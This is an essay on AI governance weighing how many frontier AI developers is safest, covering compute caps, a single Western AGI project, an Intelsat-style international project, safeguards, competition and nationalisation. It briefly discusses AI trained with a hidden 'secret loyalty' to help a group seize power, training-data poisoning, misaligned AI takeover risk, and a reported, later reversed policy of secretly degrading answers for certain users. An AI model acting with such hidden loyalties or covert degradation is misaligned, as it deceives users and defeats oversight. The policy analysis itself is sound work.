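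Governments could also encourage developers to accept regulation by letting only those who do so buy the latest chips, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes. This might reduce the number of unregulated developers without changing the total. It would work only as long as the newest chips were much better than those available elsewhere.

A limit on training compute could increase the number of developers at the frontier. Suppose governments prohibited runs above 10²⁶ operations. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its theoretical speed, a run of the maximum size would cost about $140 million, roughly what MiniMax spent on research compute in a year. The leading developers could no longer outspend their rivals on larger runs, so the limit, rather than competition, would determine that part of their sunk cost. As the market grew,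 more companies could afford to match them.

Developers could still compete on data, research and the compute they use to answer questions, so some of the spending race would continue. But if the limit succeeded, governments might have more frontier developers to monitor than when they introduced it, and each developer would need only a small improvement in methods to take the lead.

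## Whether fewer developers would be safer

Fewer developers would make safety agreements easier to reach and inspections easier to staff. But a small group that can agree to delay a dangerous model can also agree to keep prices high or to resist a law it dislikes. Anyone who wants to raise or lower the number has to weigh easier coordination against this concentration of power, and consider the effects on racing, monitoring and theft.

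### One Western project or several

The trade-offs are clearest in an extreme case. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines one in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). The paper considers whether Western countries should have a single organisation developing AGI, meaning that only one Western project would do pre-training. A government could bring this about by merging the existing developers or closing all but the leader.

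A single Western project would end the race between American companies but not the race with China. Six of the ten near-frontier developers in September 2026 were American, so merging those six would have left five worldwide, including Chinese developers such as Moonshot, which was four to six months behind.

Even the first benefit may be smaller than it looks, because teams within one project can race each other and governments can slow separate companies through regulation. Forethought adds that competition sometimes improves safety, because developers have reasons to examine their rivals' systems, publish safety research and, if customers can tell the difference, build safer products. Since then, however, Anthropic has dropped its promise to stop training, partly because its competitors were continuing.

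Having fewer developers could ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling Western chips might lengthen the American lead, and a country with a long lead can pause at the most dangerous stage and still stay ahead. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan. A large government project could also be slow and bureaucratic. If its purpose was to beat China, its leaders might find it politically harder to pause, however far ahead they were.

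### Power in one project

Forethought's main objection is that a single project would have far too much power. It would have no Western competitor with the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. And it would probably work closely with the American government, which would remove one of the checks on both the project and the government.

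At worst, a small group could use the project to seize permanent control of the country. It could do this by training the AI to have a secret loyalty, a hidden bias towards the interests of its developers or a few other people. Rival developers would be more likely than most outsiders to discover such a bias.

The government could write safeguards into the project's rules, such as limits on lobbying or a duty to let many companies adapt and sell its models. But a project without competitors could abandon these rules once it was powerful enough, whereas a company with competitors has to offer good products to survive. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against a single dominant project, argues that most people behave tolerably well partly because they depend on others of similar power, and that a project that no longer depended on anyone would escape that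 pressure. The essay grants that having several projects would remove much of this worry, though they might collude.

Some people favour planning for a single project because they think one is inevitable. Forethought disagrees, pointing out that two projects can cover their costs if revenue is more than twice the cost of training. This argument ignores competition on price and research spending, but Sutton's model includes both and still leaves room for about three leading developers in the central estimate.

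Automated research is a better reason to expect one winner. To prevent a runaway lead, Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. At the rates of progress used above, such models would be about seven months behind. If AI greatly accelerated research, the same rule would leave rivals only weeks behind, but those weeks might matter as much as seven months do now.

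### Protection against theft

A single project would have fewer security systems for a thief to attack and more money to defend them. Government help may be essential. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report which found that companies might be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights without that help.

But a single project would be a more valuable target, and some risks would grow with its size. For example, a larger staff would give spies more people to try to recruit. Forethought thinks merging projects would do more to keep models from terrorists and weaker states than from China, which has both the skill and the strongest motive to steal them.

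A commenter on an online copy of *Should there be just one western AGI project* used invented numbers to illustrate the case for merging. Suppose a thief would have a 50% chance of stealing from a single merged project, or a 33% chance of stealing from each of three separate ones. With three projects, the chance of at least one theft would be 70%. To bring that down to 50%, each project would have to cut its own risk to about 21%. This assumes that the thefts are independent and that all three models are equally good, though a model stolen from a developer a year behind would usually be worth less.

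### More chances of disaster

The same commenter raised a more serious objection to having several projects, comparing building an AGI system to drawing a ball from an urn of safe and dangerous ones. If attack is easier than defence, a single dangerous system could do more harm than the safe systems could prevent, so the world should build as few systems as possible and inspect each one carefully. More projects mean more systems even if nobody is racing, because no one can decide for all of them to stop. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly compares a race between several powers to "global Russian roulette", and adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder.

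A co-author of the note replied that a single good project might save everyone. It could find a way to make advanced AI reliably safe, show experimentally that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power, or prove that careful development can be profitable. The commenter put the chance that each achievement, if it happened, would meaningfully change the risk at 75%, 30% and 20% respectively, but doubted that companies would share valuable safety methods with competitors.

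The disagreement is largely about whether one bad project is enough to cause a disaster or one good project is enough to prevent it. Suppose each project independently has a 20% chance of building a dangerous system. With one project, the risk of disaster is 20%. With three, it is 49% if one bad project is enough and 0.8% if one good project is enough. Someone unsure which is true should prefer one project to three only if they think there is more than a 40% chance that one bad project is enough. To prefer one project to two, that chance would have to be more than 50%.

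That line may move over time. The author thought one good project would count for more at present, but that this could reverse once AI can design weapons capable of ending civilisation. Apparently the same author later commented that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

However, counting projects is only a rough way to count draws, since a project that trains ten systems draws ten times. The protection in the urn argument comes from a common decision about when to train the next system. Several developers could follow such a decision without merging, though the commenter thought rules that strict would amount to centralisation.

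### How the risk of takeover changes the answer

Forethought finds it very unclear whether merging would be good or bad. Its tentative best guess is that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It also thinks that how well either arrangement is run matters more than which one is chosen.

The note's answer depends heavily on its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The note puts the chance of a catastrophe from such AI below 10%. Suppose that merging developers would cut this risk by a quarter, and that a permanent dictatorship would be as bad as the catastrophe. If the risk starts at 8%, merging cuts it by two percentage points, so merging is worthwhile only if it adds less than two points to the risk of dictatorship. If the risk starts at 60%, merging cuts it by 15 points and could be worthwhile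 even if it adds much more to the risk of dictatorship. People who agree on every argument about power can therefore still disagree about merging because they estimate the risk from misaligned AI differently.

### Proposals for an international project

Countries could share control of a single project, which would merge their efforts without giving one government all the power. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours such a project over an American one, one led by the United Nations, or regulated private companies. The project's temporary monopoly would let its members slow down for months at a time during the most dangerous period, and no country could easily use the project to dominate the rest.

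The model is Intelsat, an organisation that governments founded in 1964 to own and run a global communications satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better comparison than the usual ones, the Manhattan Project (which built the first atomic bombs) and the physics laboratory CERN, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) also argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

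The proposed project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work. Countries that stayed out but stopped frontier training would get a share of the profits and access to some models. Those that refused to stop would lose all AI-related trade.

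The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders, so the United States or any four founders could block them. Every founder's leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres, to guard against an American takeover. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, if that is technically feasible.

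The project would need to be well ahead of everyone else for its members to slow down safely, so the proposal suggests training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. At the rates of progress used above, that would add roughly three to seven months to the project's lead. This would be enough for a short pause, but Forethought accepts that the larger runs would also bring AGI sooner. The safeguards also depend heavily on American restraint, because half the data centres would be in the United States.

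*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a single global AI project as a possible later step for ending a treaty that restricts AI development. Developers now compete with one another, whereas a single project could decide how to divide its resources between safety and progress. But it would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation between states and, if it succeeded, could become more powerful than any of its members.

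People disagree about whether merging AI developers would speed up progress. In the comments on *Should there be just one western AGI project*, one reader argued that nuclear fusion research slowed drastically after the field centralised. Another attributed the slowdown to technical obstacles that new materials have only recently begun to remove. The Manhattan Project is weak evidence either way, because there were almost no earlier Western bomb projects to merge.

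### Safeguards for a single government project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no side on merging, but describes seven features that would make an American government project safer:

- **Reporting:** technical staff would report dangerous capabilities quickly and could formally dissent without giving their names.
- **Pauses:** both staff and leaders could stop work in an emergency, and each new stage would need a safety case.
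- **Board:** technical experts would have legal power from Congress to approve or reject new training runs.
- **Audit:** internal auditors and a separate risk team would check the people managing the risks.
- **Geopolitics:** a special division would follow rival countries' progress and plan for crises, including an attempt by insiders to seize power.
- **Verification:** researchers would develop ways to check compliance with a future international agreement.
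- **Automated research:** the board would set limits on what AI could do in its own development.

Some of these measures have precedents. In 1959, the American government created a system for sending urgent intelligence to the president, and within a year the average delay had fallen from nine and a half hours to less than one. But fast reporting helps only if leaders are willing to act on bad news. The board is the most important safeguard against leaders who are unwilling, and those leaders would try to weaken it first.

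### What competition provides

Customers benefit from having several developers because they can leave one that raises prices, lowers quality or misuses their data, and have an alternative if it fails or cuts them off. Faults in a widely used model also spread to its users, and Vipra and Korinek warn that a deliberate attack on its training data could affect every business built on it. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Corrigan (2025) gives an example of such dependence from July 2024, when a failure at the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers in airports, hospitals and government agencies.

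Ten developers may provide less protection than ten independent ones would. Those that distil the same leading model could inherit its faults, and those that rent from the same cloud provider could lose service at the same time.

Corrigan cites a well-known study that found an "inverted U" relationship between competition and innovation, in which some competition leads firms to innovate more but too much leaves them with too little profit to pay for research. AT&T's telephone monopoly paid for the laboratory that produced many of the inventions behind modern electronics, but the company also held back inventions that might have hurt its business, including the answering machine. In 1956, an antitrust settlement required AT&T to license more than 7,800 patents for free, and later innovation based on them rose by 15% in fields outside telecommunications.

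This history supports having rivals, but it does not show that ten near-frontier developers are better than four. If AI seriously harms people who neither make nor buy it, faster innovation and lower prices are not always good. Vipra and Korinek note that the higher prices and lower sales of a concentrated market could then be partly beneficial.

Governments can also reduce the harm from concentration without changing the number of developers. Korinek and Vipra consider common technical standards that make it easier to switch models, and rules that stop developers from refusing or overcharging particular customers. To keep a leading developer from using its AI to extend its lead, they suggest giving outsiders quick access to its best tools and requiring it to share research. They accept that this could conflict with safety, because shared research may also spread dangerous capabilities.

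### What industry figures say about concentrated power

Dario Amodei has said he is at least somewhat uncomfortable with how much power AI companies have gained, "almost overnight, almost by accident". *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) also reports his claim that warning about risks is not in Anthropic's commercial interest. That claim is doubtful, since a reputation for caution can attract customers and staff. But his remark about power is harder to dismiss as marketing, because it gives regulators a reason to look at his own company.

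*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that OpenAI, in its charter, expresses concern about a late race that leaves no time for safety precautions. OpenAI is also one of the main participants in that race. Vipra and Korinek were wary when the heads of OpenAI and Google called for regulation in 2023, because large companies can bear the cost of new rules more easily than small ones.

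Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that centralising AI for safety lets a few companies decide who may do research. He cites a policy under which Anthropic could secretly worsen its model's answers for users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski wants a publicly supported research commons with enough computing power to work at the frontier. He is helping to set one up, so he too has an interest in the outcome.

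### One, four or ten

The comparison below covers the whole world, so "one" means that no Chinese or other rival exists.

| Criterion | One developer | Three or four | Ten or more | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to race | None from rivals | Strong without a binding rule | Usually stronger | Theoretical models and a few small experiments |
| Ease of agreement | None needed | Possible with communication and quick detection | Difficult | Cartel experiments and four voluntary agreements |
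| Ease of monitoring | One organisation, but no rivals to expose it | Manageable | Harder without more inspectors | Calculations and staffing figures |
| Security against theft | One very valuable target | A few valuable targets | Many targets, some probably weak | Argument only |
| Concentration of power | Extreme | High, with a risk of collusion | Lower | History for prices and innovation, argument only for political power |

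The evidence is strongest on whether fewer developers would find it easier to agree, but even that comes mostly from students playing market games, not from companies facing a catastrophe. Nobody has observed a world with only one AGI project, so the claims about coups and a global monopoly rest on argument and distant analogies.

Three or four developers looks like a better compromise than one or ten. Going from ten to four would make agreement and monitoring easier while leaving each developer with capable rivals. Going from four to one would remove those rivals, and would end the race only if it happened worldwide. The market will probably produce three or four leading developers without intervention, which weakens the case for forcing the number down. Developers behind the leaders are a harder problem, because they can undermine an agreement but also keep prices down and give customers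 an alternative.

### Policies that change the number

Merger control can stop a leading developer from buying its rivals. Corrigan recommends watching partnerships that work like takeovers, and suggests separating the cloud businesses of Google, Amazon and Microsoft from the rest of each company. Separation would help developers that rent computing power, but could weaken Google's AI work by cutting off a source of funding. Merger control also cannot keep a developer in business. If the market has room for only three leading developers, a fourth may fail even if regulators block its takeover.

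**Public computing** would mainly add followers. Corrigan describes proposals for a government-run cloud that would rent computing power to developers on better terms than private companies offer. By the earlier estimate, staying a year behind the frontier in 2030 would take $3–13 billion of research compute a year, so supporting two followers could cost up to $26 billion a year. A smaller programme could still pay for independent safety research.

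Open-weight release has so far created few near-frontier developers. Corrigan favours public funding for open models because they make users less dependent on a few companies, but nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

Licensing could reduce the number of developers by making it expensive to qualify, which would hurt followers most. But a licence can also limit what developers build instead of how many there are. Forethought suggests that a central body could approve each training run that would produce a significantly more capable model. This could address much of the urn argument while leaving several companies in competition. In Gan's race model, a common rule reduced the risk far more than removing a laboratory did, which also supports this approach.

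**Nationalisation** would change the number most. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes government ownership and treats calls for nationalisation as a familiar response to powerful new technologies. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the American government could try to use the Defense Production Act to take the computing power needed for frontier training, though the legality is contested. The government might therefore not need to buy the companies. A government that owned its country's only frontier developer would also be responsible for regulating it, so independent checks would have to come from the legislature, the courts or other countries.
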